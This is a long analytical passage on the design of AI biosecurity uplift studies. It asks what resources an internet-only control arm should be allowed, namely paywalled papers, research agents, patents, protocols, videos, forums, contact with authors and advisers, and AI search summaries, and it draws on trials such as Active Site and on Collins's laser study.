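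### Whether research agents can open paywalled papers

A research agent is a system built on a language model that searches for papers, reads them and writes up an answer by itself. Agents may widen the gap between the arms less than expected, because they too are limited to the open literature. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), which describes an agent called Deep Research, states that this agent and similar ones can't read paywalled content. The developers attribute this to the cost of licences that allow software to fetch articles.

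Their agent has two modes, which resemble the first two rows of the access table. The fast mode reads only titles, abstracts and citations. The deep mode downloads the full text of papers where it can, from open-access archives and directly from publishers, and picks out relevant passages. The developers estimate that relying on these sources could leave out about half of the relevant literature, depending on the field. They cite earlier surveys in which more than 80% of papers in tropical medicine were free but fewer than 10% in pharmacy, so the effect could range from slight to severe depending on the task.

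*Rethinking the AI Scientist* also cites a 2025 comparison by Lau and Golder, in which AI literature tools limited to open access found 39.5% of the relevant studies and conventional searches found 94.5%. A gap that large may result more from how the tools search than from paywalls, because a tool can find a paywalled study from its abstract.

Agents that rely on Crossref, a registry of publications that much scholarly software uses, may also miss abstracts that a novice could find by typing a title into PubMed. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* tested Crossref with the same 4,000 papers and found no abstract for a quarter of them, including all 360 from Elsevier and all 105 from the American Chemical Society.

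Paywalls no longer limit agents if the participant has a subscription. A student can download a paywalled paper through the university library and upload it to the model. An agent that operates the participant's own browser has the browser's logins, so it may be able to open subscription journals without its own licence. The library login then helps the model arm more than the internet-only arm, because a novice reads one paper at a time, while an agent could work through dozens in the same session.

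The usual description of the model arm, as the internet-only arm plus a model, is therefore less precise than it sounds. If students in both arms can use a library login, a study needs to state whether participants may upload papers to the model and whether an agent may use their accounts. Publishers' licences may forbid either, and banning them for legal reasons will lower the model arm's success rate, much as a ban on shadow libraries lowers the baseline.

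## Patents, public databases, written protocols and videos

A participant without a library login can still read patents, search public databases, follow a supplier's instructions and watch laboratory techniques on video, nearly all of it free. Research teams seldom name these sources in a resource rule, perhaps because nobody would think of forbidding them. Permitting them raises the baseline only if participants know the sources exist, can find the right item and understand it.

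The last column of this table covers the seven studies compared earlier and counts a source only if a study names it. The Los Alamos rule let participants consult any online materials, which includes the other free sources.

| Source | What it contains | Who can read it | How usable for a novice | Rules that name it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Descriptions of inventions, often with examples | Anyone | Hard to find and hard to follow | None |
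| Literature and sequence databases | References and abstracts; the sequences of genes and proteins | Anyone | Easy to search, hard to interpret | OpenAI; Hong and colleagues (literature only) |
| Protocol collections | Step-by-step methods | Anyone for some, subscribers for others | Good, if the novice picks a suitable one | None |
| Suppliers' instructions | Steps for using one product | Anyone | Good, once the novice knows which product | Los Alamos pilot; Hong and colleagues |
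| Free video platforms | Demonstrations of varying quality | Anyone | Good | Hong and colleagues |
| Subscription video journals | Filmed research methods | Mostly subscribers | Good, though made for researchers | None |

### Patents

An inventor who wants a patent, an exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, has to explain the invention publicly. According to *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (Ouellette, 2012), United States law requires the inventor to use "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that enable a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, obliges member countries to impose a similar duty. Patent offices typically publish an application 18 months after the inventor files it, and anyone can read the full text online.

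Patents may help someone with no access to journals, but the law only requires them to be detailed enough for a skilled reader, who may still have to experiment as long as the effort isn't "undue". A patent can therefore leave out steps that a skilled reader would fill in from experience but a novice would need. Inventors also write for patent examiners and courts, so a useful passage may be buried in pages of legal claims.

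Even trained scientists have mixed views of patents. Ouellette e-mailed 1,078 nanotechnology researchers in October 2010 and analysed 211 replies, about three-quarters of them from academic laboratories. Of the respondents, 64% had read a patent. Among those who read patents for scientific rather than legal reasons, 60% found useful technical information, but they make up only 30% of everyone who replied. Only 38% of patent readers thought the patents they read were reproducible. Four out of five researchers didn't reply, and those who did may have been more interested in patents.

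One respondent quoted in Ouellette's IPWatchdog article (2013) trusted patents more than papers because "academic researchers purposely remove essential steps for reproducing data". Ouellette read several patents closely and found that they contained technical details missing from the scientific literature, but also left out details needed to repeat the work without significant effort.

Survey results differ on how many scientists consult patents, partly because the surveys covered different groups and used different questions. In a 1994 survey that Ouellette reviews, 49.1% of research managers at US manufacturing firms rated patents a moderately or very important source for a recent project, compared with 61.8% for publications. In late 2004, only 5% of academic bench scientists in biomedicine regularly checked for patents related to their work, according to The Scientist's *Tying Up Science*.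 That question may have measured checks for legal obstacles more than reading for methods. Researchers in biotechnology and chemistry use patents for technical information more than those in other fields, according to *Who reads patents?* (Ouellette, 2017).

If many professional scientists ignore patents, undergraduates with little laboratory experience probably use them even less. Allowing patents is therefore unlikely to change the baseline much, at least for standard techniques that textbooks and suppliers explain better. Patents might help the model arm more, because a model can put their legal prose into plain language, and they would then complement the model.

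### Literature and sequence databases

Novices can find papers through literature databases such as PubMed, with the access limits described earlier. Sequence databases hold the order of the chemical units in genes and proteins. Anyone can look up the human insulin gene for free, but the sequence doesn't explain how to get harmless bacteria to make insulin, so a novice gains little from it without training or someone to explain it.

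It is unclear from the published rules whether control groups could use sequence databases. OpenAI allowed "online databases" without giving examples. The examples in Hong and colleagues' table are PubMed and two preprint servers, which are all collections of papers.

The omission probably had little effect on the Active Site baseline, because the researchers gave every participant the sequences for the cloning task, including those of 17 DNA fragments and the two plasmids they had to build. The hard part was working out which fragments and reagents to use. Hong and colleagues found that participants in the model arm submitted their first request for materials sooner than those in the internet-only arm, but that the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. The rule on databases would matter much more in a study where participants had to find the sequences themselves.

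### Written protocols

A novice usually needs a protocol, a set of step-by-step instructions, more than the paper that first reported the technique, because a paper's methods section is seldom a substitute. *Reproducibility2020*, a report on the reliability of biomedical research, notes that published methods usually lack step-by-step protocols that specify every relevant variable. Some authors write that they worked "as previously described" without mentioning what they changed. In a *Nature* survey, nearly half of researchers felt that incomplete descriptions hindered attempts to reproduce methods.

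Detailed know-how often stays within the research group that developed a technique. *Protocols.io* (Teytelman, Stoliartchouk and colleagues, 2016) explains that this know-how is often too detailed for a journal article. A novice with a library login therefore gets fewer usable instructions than the number of extra papers suggests.

Teytelman and colleagues describe one remedy, an open-access site called protocols.io where scientists post and discuss detailed methods. *Combining ontologies and workflows to design formal protocols for biological laboratories* (2010) lists several predecessors. Protocol-Online, a web database of life-science protocols, appeared in 1999. Two journals followed in 2006. *Nature Protocols* publishes written methods, and JoVE publishes filmed ones with step-by-step instructions and experts' comments on possible problems. Both journals now keep much of their content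 behind a subscription, so a rule that allows "protocol sites" gives participants with subscriptions access to more material than others.

Suppliers' instructions are often easier for a beginner to follow, because the supplier wrote them for one product and wants customers to succeed with it. A kit for extracting DNA from harmless bacteria comes with numbered steps, volumes and waiting times. But a novice has to know which kit to use, and the inventory in the Active Site trial included irrelevant reagents, so participants had to recognise a product before its instructions could help them.

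*Biocoder* (2010), a paper about a programming language for writing protocols, describes an experiment that suggests a good protocol can guide someone through unfamiliar lab work. An undergraduate intern who had never worked with plants used a written protocol as her only reference to extract plant DNA, copy a gene, insert it into a plasmid and grow the plasmid in bacteria, a process that takes about a week. Her supervising professor judged the result comparable to those of earlier interns.

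In the Active Site trial, only 18% of the internet-only arm succeeded at cloning, which uses some of the same techniques. The comparison is loose because the intern was one person who probably had some bench experience, and the trial had a stricter pass mark, requiring two plasmids with essentially perfect sequences. But she also started with a protocol that one laboratory had used successfully for years, while the trial's participants received only an objective and had to find a method themselves.

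The difference between finding a protocol and following one matters when researchers decide which resources to allow. If they give both arms a working protocol, the internet-only arm may get some of the help the model would provide, as may have happened when Zhang and colleagues provided the key paper. If they allow only protocol sites, the baseline also reflects how well novices choose among dozens of versions of the same method.

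### YouTube in the Active Site trial

A novice can read in a written protocol that cells should be detached gently from a flask, but a video can show how gently. YouTube and other free platforms have many demonstrations of standard techniques by suppliers, universities and individual scientists, though nobody checks them all for accuracy. A participant without a subscription to the video journal JoVE probably loses little when learning to grow cells or measure small volumes, but the subscription matters more for specialised methods that few people have filmed.

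In the trial's exit surveys, both arms rated YouTube above any single model. That could have happened even if as many people found at least one model helpful as found YouTube helpful. The model arm had models from three companies, so participants who found AI helpful could split their answers among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while YouTube had no close rival among video sites.

The surveys also recorded how opinions of the models changed between the second week and the eighth. People in the model arm became less convinced that the models were helping them. People in the internet-only arm, who had no models, became more convinced that models would have helped, perhaps because they hadn't had to rely on them.

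Search records avoid this problem, and they are the source of the odds ratios given earlier for YouTube searching and success at cell culture, 1.62 in the internet-only arm and 1.08 in the model arm. Each ratio is for one standard deviation more searching, roughly the gap between an average user and a fairly heavy one. Multiplying the internet-only arm's odds by 1.62 would raise its success rate from 55% to 67%. For both arms combined, the odds ratio was 1.45 (95% interval 0.96 to 2.18).

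The association in the internet-only arm falls just short of statistical significance, and either persistence or ability could explain some of it. In the same analysis, people in that arm with higher scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed, with an odds ratio of 1.95 per standard deviation (1.11 to 3.44). If those people also searched more, YouTube would look more useful than it was.

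Attendance could also explain some of the association between searching and success. The analysis included everyone who started, and 12 people in the internet-only arm didn't meet the trial's attendance requirement. Only two of them succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of the other 64. If the researchers counted each person's total searches, people who left early would have searched little and mostly failed, which would create an association even if the videos were useless. But the model arm had nearly the same pattern of attendance and success, and its success had almost no association with searching, so attendance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

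### Trials that assigned people to watch videos

The Active Site trial did not randomly assign participants to watch videos, but trials in medical, nursing and dental education have done so for manual skills that resemble laboratory work in some ways.

In *Does an instructional video as a stand-alone tool promote the acquisition of...*, Ott, Demare and colleagues (2024) had 78 final-year medical students learn to insert a needle into the upper-arm bone, using a training model. One group watched a ten-minute video, and the other practised for ten minutes with the equipment but no instructions. The video group averaged 14.8 out of 20 and the practice group 7.7.

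A week later the groups swapped. The students who now watched the video scored 15.9, while those who had watched it the week before and now practised scored 12.5. In a second study, 60 other students watched a video and practised back to back, and averaged 16.5 in either order. People seem to forget part of a video within a week, but this matters less in a study where participants can replay it whenever they like.

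Those figures overstate what a video would add for an internet-only participant, who can at least read written sources online. The researchers also made both the video and the scoring checklist, so the video probably covered the steps that the assessors marked.

Comparing video with text is a fairer test for a resource rule. Salina, Ruffinengo and colleagues (2012), in *Effectiveness of an educational video as an instrument to refresh and reinforce...*, randomly assigned 223 nursing students to a video on how to turn a patient onto their side or a written description with the same words in the same order. The students had learned the technique in class a month earlier and had ten minutes to refresh their memory.

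The video group scored 42.95 out of 53 and the text group 36.76, a difference of 6.19 points (95% interval 4.06 to 8.32). That is about 12% of the scale, against 36% in the first comparison by Ott and colleagues. Watching the movement still helped when both groups had the same verbal instructions. But the assessors tested students immediately afterwards, and the students were refreshing a skill they had already practised, so the result may not apply to complete beginners.

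Video may also replace some of the help a person would give. In *Live demonstration versus procedural video* (2015), 49 dental students learned a laboratory procedure from either a live demonstration or a video. Their average marks were 6.69 with the live demonstration and 6.78 with the video. With so few students, a true difference of about one mark in either direction is still plausible.

*Audiovisual Resources on the Teaching Process in Surgical Technique* (2015) measured how much help students asked for. Twelve pairs of beginners had the usual teaching, and another twelve had the same teaching plus a video. Pairs with the video asked 6.6 questions on average while operating, against 16.3 for the others, and their teachers stepped in 1.8 times instead of 9.1. They also finished about eight minutes sooner, but chance could explain that difference. This is useful evidence for uplift studies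 that forbid participants to ask anyone for help, because it suggests that a video can reduce their need for it.

Not every trial favours video on every task. *The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training in...* (2026), a review, includes a 2013 trial that compared on-demand videos with live demonstrations. Students who had the videos did better than those who had live demonstrations on two diabetes-related tasks, but no better at examining the thyroid.

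*Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) provides the strongest evidence against learning by watching. In six experiments with 2,225 people, the more often people watched someone perform a skill without practising it, the more confident they became that they could do it too. Their performance at throwing darts, doing the moonwalk and playing an online game did not improve.

These findings are compatible because the tasks require different kinds of learning. A dart-thrower already knows what to do, and the difficulty is in the physical movement. In the needle and nursing trials, assessors awarded points for carrying out the right steps correctly, and people can learn many of those steps by watching. Laboratory work requires both kinds of learning. A video can show novices that they should keep the lid of a dish partly closed, but only practice will make their hands steady with a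 pipette. Participants in the Active Site trial had eight weeks to practise, so they had many chances to find out that a technique was harder than it looked. The illusion of skill may still have inflated YouTube's rating in the exit surveys.

### Why the rule matters more at the bench

In a text task, participants mostly need facts and reasoning that someone has already written down, and video is a slow way to get them. Participants in OpenAI's study had about 20 to 30 minutes for each task. A ten-minute video would have taken a third of that time or more, while a search engine could find the relevant paragraph in seconds. Forbidding video in such a study would probably have hardly any effect on the baseline.

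Bench work requires participants to recognise and handle things. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than written exchanges with a model can. If videos taught this tacit knowledge, blocking them might have brought the cell culture baseline much closer to what a person with only a textbook could achieve.

The effect on measured uplift is harder to predict, because the model arm would have lost the videos too. Suppose, for illustration, that the trial's odds ratios were causal and that everyone had searched YouTube one standard deviation less. The internet-only arm's success rate at cell culture would fall from 55% to about 43%, and the model arm's from 69% to about 67%. The risk ratio would rise from 1.25 to 1.55, so a narrower rule would have increased the same models' measured relative gain from 25% to 55%.

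The data can't support that prediction. If the true odds ratio were at the lower end of its interval for the internet-only arm (0.99) and the upper end for the model arm (2.30), the same change would reduce the risk ratio to about 0.88. The size of the range is a reason to set the rule on video before a wet-lab study and keep it the same in any repeat.

That rule needs more detail than "YouTube allowed". A participant who can prop a phone beside the work and pause after each step can follow a video more easily than one who has to walk back to a desk. Active Site supplied phones as well as laptops, so a study that copied its table of websites but kept screens out of the laboratory would not reproduce its conditions. Designers should also state whether participants have access to subscription video journals.

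Search counts are a poor measure of viewing, because someone who replays one video ten times may search only once. Hong and colleagues also recorded the hours participants spent on the most used websites. Repeating the cell culture analysis with hours on YouTube, among people who attended the whole trial, would give a better idea of how much video contributed to the baseline.

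## Forums, e-mail and help from other people

A novice who has already watched the videos and read the protocol, but whose cells keep dying, would normally ask someone for help. The Active Site trial didn't allow this. Of the other six studies compared earlier, only the Los Alamos pilot clearly gave participants any outside help. A resource rule may need to treat different kinds of help differently.

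| Kind of help | Follow-up questions? | Usual wait | What limits it | Active Site rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading old forum answers | No | None | Somebody must already have asked | Allowed |
| Posting a question | Yes | Minutes to days | Nobody may reply | Forbidden |
| Writing to a paper's author | Yes | Days to weeks | Authors may ignore strangers | Forbidden |
| Asking a colleague | Yes | Minutes | The person has to know one | Forbidden |
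| Paying an adviser | Yes | Depends on the arrangement | Money, and finding someone willing | Forbidden |

The trial's table of sources doesn't list colleagues or paid advisers, but its general ban on outside help covers both. The two arms also worked in separate spaces.

### Why studies forbid contact

Hong and colleagues explain that read-only access to forums prevents "real-time external assistance". That reason fits a chatroom better than e-mail, since an author who replies after four days isn't helping in real time. Their stated aim of simulating a novice who acquires laboratory skills "without external assistance" justifies the whole ban more convincingly, because someone who can write to a specialist has access to such assistance.

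Allowing help from other people would also be a problem in almost any uplift study, because participants would get very different amounts of it. Half of the people in the trial studied biological subjects, and some of them probably knew a graduate student who grew cells every week. Random assignment would keep such contacts from biasing the comparison, but they would make it noisier. Because so few participants succeeded on the core tasks, a single participant with help from someone in a virology laboratory could have changed the result noticeably.

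People who answer questions would also become part of the experiment without agreeing to it. A scientist who spends an hour replying to a student may not like learning that the student was a paid research subject. The problem is worse in a planning study, where participants pretend to be attackers and would have to either mislead or alarm anyone they wrote to.

A question posted publicly could reveal the task to participants in the other arm or in a later trial. The answers might also end up in the training data of later models, which would make the task harder to reuse. Existing forum answers cause none of these problems because everyone in the study can read the same ones and nobody outside it has to do anything.

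### A model against nobody to ask

The ban on asking other people for help probably favours the models. People in the Active Site model arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, while the internet-only arm had nobody to put such questions to. The trial therefore compared having a model with having nobody to ask, which is not how people usually learn laboratory work, since most have a teacher.

A study could instead let both arms ask anyone they like, so the model is still the only planned difference between them. This would be closer to real life for most learners, but it would also bring back the noise and the problem of consent.

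The usual defence of the ban is that many of the people safety researchers worry about have no expert to ask. Someone who works alone may not know any biologists, and someone with a harmful purpose may not dare to approach one, because a question can give them away. For these people, the right comparison is between having a model and having no one to ask. It should measure what the model adds, provided that they can also use the model without attracting attention.

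Some people of concern have trained colleagues or are experts themselves. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A study whose control group is novices who can't ask anyone for help provides little evidence of what a model would add for people like these.

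A member of the trial team acknowledges this limit in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. They write that the study directly addressed a single threat model (a description of who might cause harm and how), in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. They add that studies of AI helping teams of experts would be much harder, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. They still think the trial is informative about other threats, because models' scores on biology tests in different domains tend to rise and fall together. This correlation is a reason to expect models' abilities to carry over from one threat to another, but it doesn't help estimate the baseline, which depends on what people can do without a model.

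Each rule about contact therefore suits a different person:

- **Read-only access** fits someone who works alone and can't or won't ask for help.
- **Posting and e-mail** fit someone who works alone but is willing to approach strangers.
- **A colleague on call** fits a student or employee in a laboratory, or a small group with one trained member.
- **A paid specialist** fits an organisation with money.

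A study that uses read-only access probably has too low a baseline for a policymaker who has an organised group in mind. Its uplift estimate could be too high or too low, because a group with a trained member may need the model less but may also ask it better questions.

### Building a laser from the literature

How much the ban lowers the baseline depends on how much people learn from each other that they can't learn by reading. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of such knowledge, which he called tacit, and the best-known evidence for it comes from a sociologist's study of lasers.

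*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes visits to seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new kind of gas laser in the summer of 1971. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device the year before. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

Several groups had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded that way. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article shows you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The laboratories that got a laser working had learned through visits and phone calls to a laboratory that already had one, or by taking on somebody who had worked there. Of the 12 transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped, four involved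 people moving for a long period.

Some authors held details back, but more detailed articles didn't remove the need to talk. One later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it first phoned the authors to check the measurements, and after the call chose a different material for the electrodes.

Personal contact was unreliable too. Groups often visited a working laser, went home, failed to build their own and had to visit again. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group tried this and could not do it. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved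 perhaps six months and £2,000. He later reported that nobody succeeded when their informant was a go-between who hadn't built a working laser.

The banister rail is a useful example for uplift studies because the missing knowledge was easy to put into words. Once somebody discovered that rough electrodes work, one sentence in a forum would have been enough to share it, and a model trained on that forum might have repeated it. Other knowledge was harder to pass on in writing. An experienced member of the Canadian laboratory noticed that another group's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer, which people thought was unimportant at the time. A beginner would not have known to ask about it, in a forum or anywhere else.

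In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins says that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on separate pieces of information. If he is right, a short exchange with an expert will also leave out a lot, and the internet-only arm differs more from someone with a real teacher than from someone who can send e-mails.

There are good reasons not to apply the laser study directly to a trial like Active Site's. Collins interviewed professional physicists about a device that its own inventors only partly understood (one had four contradictory theories of how it worked). He didn't assign anyone to work with or without contact. People have grown cells in flasks for decades, and many written and filmed explanations are available. They traditionally learn the technique from a mentor, but more than half of the trial's internet-only arm managed without one.

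A ban on contacting other people probably hinders participants less with a standard technique than with a recent one that only a few laboratories have mastered. A Nature editorial makes a related point about threats, quoting an assessment that tacit knowledge "may be an important limiting factor" in what unskilled people can do with advances in science.

### How often authors answer

*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports on the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020 and set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The team drafted a protocol from each paper and its supplementary files, then sent the draft to the original authors with questions about whatever was missing.

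None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough to repeat without asking the original researchers for details. Seventeen (9%) needed only a few clarifications, such as a product's catalogue number. About half needed moderate clarification or more. For one of the worst-described experiments, the team had to ask how many cells the researchers used and on which days they took measurements.

The team then rated how helpful the authors were for each experiment:

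| Authors' response | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely helpful | 51 | 26% |
| Very helpful | 28 | 15% |
| Moderately helpful | 18 | 9% |
| Somewhat helpful | 18 | 9% |
| Minimally helpful | 17 | 9% |
| Not at all helpful, or no reply | 61 | 32% |

For six of the 53 papers, no author answered, despite repeated requests. Some authors replied that they saw no value in repeating the work. Some contacted former colleagues at other institutions to track down details, while others answered a question about a particular step by saying they had used "a standard procedure". Longer lists of questions got slightly less helpful answers, but the correlation was weak (−0.20).

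Going by these numbers, a ban on e-mail could take away a considerable resource. Suppose a participant has a 41% chance of a very or extremely helpful reply from any one author, and several authors have published the same method. Writing to three of them would then give roughly a 79% chance of at least one such reply (1 − 0.59³), if the replies are independent.

A novice would probably do worse than Errington and colleagues, who were professional scientists with a formal project behind them and knew exactly what to ask. But authors may have been wary of people checking their results, and might be kinder to a student. Errington and colleagues also had to match the original experiments closely. *Reproducibility2020* notes that a reader who can't get the original protocol from the authors may be unable to reproduce the work. However, a novice who only wants a technique to work can often use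 a different method.

Time is another limit. The project took an average of 30 weeks from choosing a paper to submitting a protocol for review. Much of that time was spent reading and drafting, so the figure doesn't measure how slowly authors reply, but it is almost four times the length of the Active Site trial. In one case the original researchers agreed to share a piece of DNA, and more than a year later the two institutions still hadn't finished the paperwork.

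Help from authors didn't guarantee success either. The team started 76 experiments using protocols reviewed by outside experts. They had to change the procedure in 51 and could fully make the necessary changes in only 21. If trained scientists often got stuck even with a reviewed protocol and the authors' advice, a novice with an e-mail account would often get stuck too. The evidence suggests that allowing e-mail would raise the baseline for specialised methods, by an amount that depends heavily on who writes to whom.

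### Question sites and the length of a study

Allowing participants to post questions matters only if somebody answers in time. A posted question would have been nearly useless in a short planning study like OpenAI's. In an eight-week laboratory study, an answer that arrives after three days is still useful, because the participant will probably be making another attempt.

None of the seven studies reports how often biology forums answer a beginner's question, or how quickly. Researchers could measure this without posting anything, because Stack Exchange, the network that includes Biology Stack Exchange, displays the date of each question and answer. They could sample a few hundred questions about the techniques in their trial and count how many received a useful answer within a day, a week and the length of the study. The result would somewhat overstate how well forums serve novices, who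 tend to ask vague questions, and some sites close questions that look like homework.

The answer may also be changing. New questions on Stack Overflow, the network's much larger site for programmers, have fallen steeply since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Biology sites have probably been affected to some extent too, but they draw on different people, so the size of any drop can't be inferred from the programming figures. When someone asks a chatbot instead of a forum, nobody else can read the answer later.

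If people ask their questions privately instead of on public forums, the internet-only arm might find fewer public discussions of new instruments and kits each year. Standard techniques would hardly be affected, since the old answers are still there. A repeat of the Active Site trial would then have a slightly lower baseline under the same written rule, and the measured uplift might rise even if the models had not improved. Researchers who repeat a study could guard against this by recording which forum pages participants opened and how old the pages were.

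### A group with a human adviser

A study could avoid most of the objections to outside contact by providing its own advisers. The researchers would hire people who have agreed to take part, give every participant in one group the same access to them, and keep all the questions inside the study. Practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed mentioned groups like this, but none of the seven studies used one. The Los Alamos pilot came closest, but its expert helped both arms, so the effect of that help can't be measured.

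The simplest version has three groups. The success rates below are invented.

| Group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% |
| Internet and a language model | 20% |
| Internet and a human adviser | 30% |

In this example, the model doubles the success rate of people with nobody to ask, and provides half the benefit of an adviser (10 percentage points instead of 20). Both results would be useful to a policymaker. The first measures how much the model helps an isolated novice. The second shows how far the model is from replacing an expert, and could be a reference point for comparing later models, as long as the advisers are equally good each time.

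Using the earlier approximation for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the researchers would need about 60 people in each group to show that the adviser helps, about 200 to show that the model helps, and about 290 to show that the adviser helps more than the model. Three groups of 290 would be nearly six times the size of the Active Site trial.

That trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Most of the costs were fixed, and another model is easy to add once participants are in place, but human advisers have to be paid for every hour they are available. If 77 people each asked an adviser 23 questions a day, as the model arm asked its models, and each answer took two minutes, the advisers would need 59 hours a day to reply, or seven or eight people typing without a break through both daily sessions. Participants would probably ask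 a person fewer questions, out of politeness or embarrassment. This reluctance is a real difference between a model and a colleague, so the study should record it and not try to remove it.

The designers would also have to decide what kind of adviser to provide. An adviser who answers typed questions is a fair comparison with a model, but one who stands at the bench can notice mistakes the novice doesn't know about, such as the one with the transformer in the laser study. Having an adviser at the bench is also closer to how people learn laboratory work. The laser builders' trouble with go-betweens suggests choosing advisers who have carried out the techniques themselves. A fourth group with both an adviser and a model could show whether the adviser complements the model or substitutes for it.

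A much cheaper option, which would fit into an ordinary two-arm trial, is to have people in the internet-only arm write down any questions they want to ask an expert, and to leave them unanswered. Writing out a problem can help to solve it, so the other arm should do the same. After the trial, experts would judge how many of the questions a short reply could have settled. This wouldn't measure how many more people would have succeeded with help, but it would show whether participants were mostly stuck on things that someone could have told them, which would indicate whether a full adviser group is worth the money.

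## Blocking AI answers and checking that the rules were kept

Participants who can't ask a colleague for help will probably use a search engine, and for many searches Google now shows a summary written by its Gemini model, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results. Members of the internet-only arm who read one have had help from AI, even if they didn't want it. This is contamination, which means any use of AI by that arm, whether deliberate or unnoticed. Researchers who want to study people using the web without AI now have to remove the AI themselves.

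### Where AI appears on the web

Some websites other than search engines also give visitors AI answers. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment from late 2024 in which The Washington Post showed some readers an AI answer above the results of its own site search. Hong and colleagues let participants read threads on the discussion site Reddit but blocked its AI feature, Reddit Answers, even for the model arm, which could use models from only three companies. A rule that allows a website therefore also has to state whether participants may use the site's AI assistant.

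Web pages written with a model are harder to exclude than AI tools. Firewalls block the tools, but a novice reading a troubleshooting guide usually can't tell whether a person wrote it. Researchers could allow only pages from before chatbots became common, but participants would then lose everything newer. Both arms can read pages written with a model, so these pages affect the comparison in the same way as any other web source.

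### How often AI summaries appear

Estimates of how often Google shows AI Overviews differ widely because researchers counted different kinds of search. Pew Research Center studied the Google searches people made in March 2025. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries from a US location. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives figures from Similarweb and Semrush, which track search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions with a median length of 31 words.

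| Source | Searches counted | Date | Share with an AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All searches in the study | March 2025 | 18% |
| Pew Research Center | One or two words | March 2025 | 8% |
| Pew Research Center | Ten words or more | March 2025 | 53% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries, not questions | March–April 2026 | 9.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries, questions | March–April 2026 | 64.7% |
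| Search Engine Roundtable | All queries (Similarweb) | July 2026 | About 43% |
| Search Engine Roundtable | All queries (Semrush) | July 2026 | About 48% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | September 2026 | 96.4% |

Similarweb's figure had risen from about 15%, so the increase is probably real and not just a result of different methods. A novice in a laboratory is more likely to type a full question, such as why some cells have come loose from a flask, than a celebrity's name. Without blocking, the rate for an internet-only arm would therefore probably be closer to the figures for questions than to the average for all searches. Health questions are the closest match in the table, but they are not about laboratory work.

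AI summaries may appear less often for the dangerous questions in a planning study. Xu and colleagues quote Google's statement that it holds back summaries on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics", though Google doesn't publish its criteria. Blocking summaries might therefore make little difference to people planning a fictitious attack, but more to people learning to grow harmless cells.

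AI summaries also change how much people read. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same 18% share as Pew and appears to use the same data, found that people clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. People may ask different questions when summaries appear, so this comparison can't show that the summaries caused the drop. A randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen provides better evidence. It involved 1,000 users over two weeks, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). Xu and colleagues report that AI Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid results by 38% in the experiment and increased searches without any click by 33%, and that users reported no greater satisfaction.

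Figures for all searches are less consistent. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports that 68% of US Google searches ended without a click in early 2026, up from 60% in 2024. PPC Land describes desktop data from the first quarter of 2026 suggesting that clicks improved somewhat overall, despite heavy losses on searches that show summaries. The desktop data may be more relevant to studies in which people work on laptops, but they average over many searches that show no summary.

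An internet-only arm with summaries switched on would therefore get some answers from a model and probably open fewer pages. Either change could alter the baseline, and the two could shift it in opposite directions if the summaries are wrong.

### Rules, logs and firewalls

OpenAI relied on supervision. It threatened to disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including search-engine features such as Google's Search Generative Experience, the forerunner of AI Overviews. A proctor in the room watched the experts' screens, a check OpenAI describes only for the experts. Very few of the experts used language models every day outside the study, compared with around half the students, so the closest supervision went to the people who were probably least tempted to use AI. The likely reason is security, because some of the experts had the version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse.

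Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. Their internet-only participants avoided AI Overviews by using Google's "Web" tab, which lists ordinary links, but anyone who forgets and searches the usual way may see a summary before switching. The study's platform logged every call to the models it hosted, so the researchers could check whether anyone used those models when they weren't supposed to. The logs would not show chatbot use on a participant's phone, and the researchers write that they "cannot rule out" use elsewhere.

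They trusted their participants because most of those doing the written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for better answers. That is sensible, but it doesn't cover the 47 people with programming experience who worked on the coding problems and may be especially used to asking a model for help.

Active Site tried to make AI unavailable by using firewalls on the study's devices and network to block "all known LLM-based tools", including AI Overviews and AI companies' websites. It also used software to record participants' browsing.

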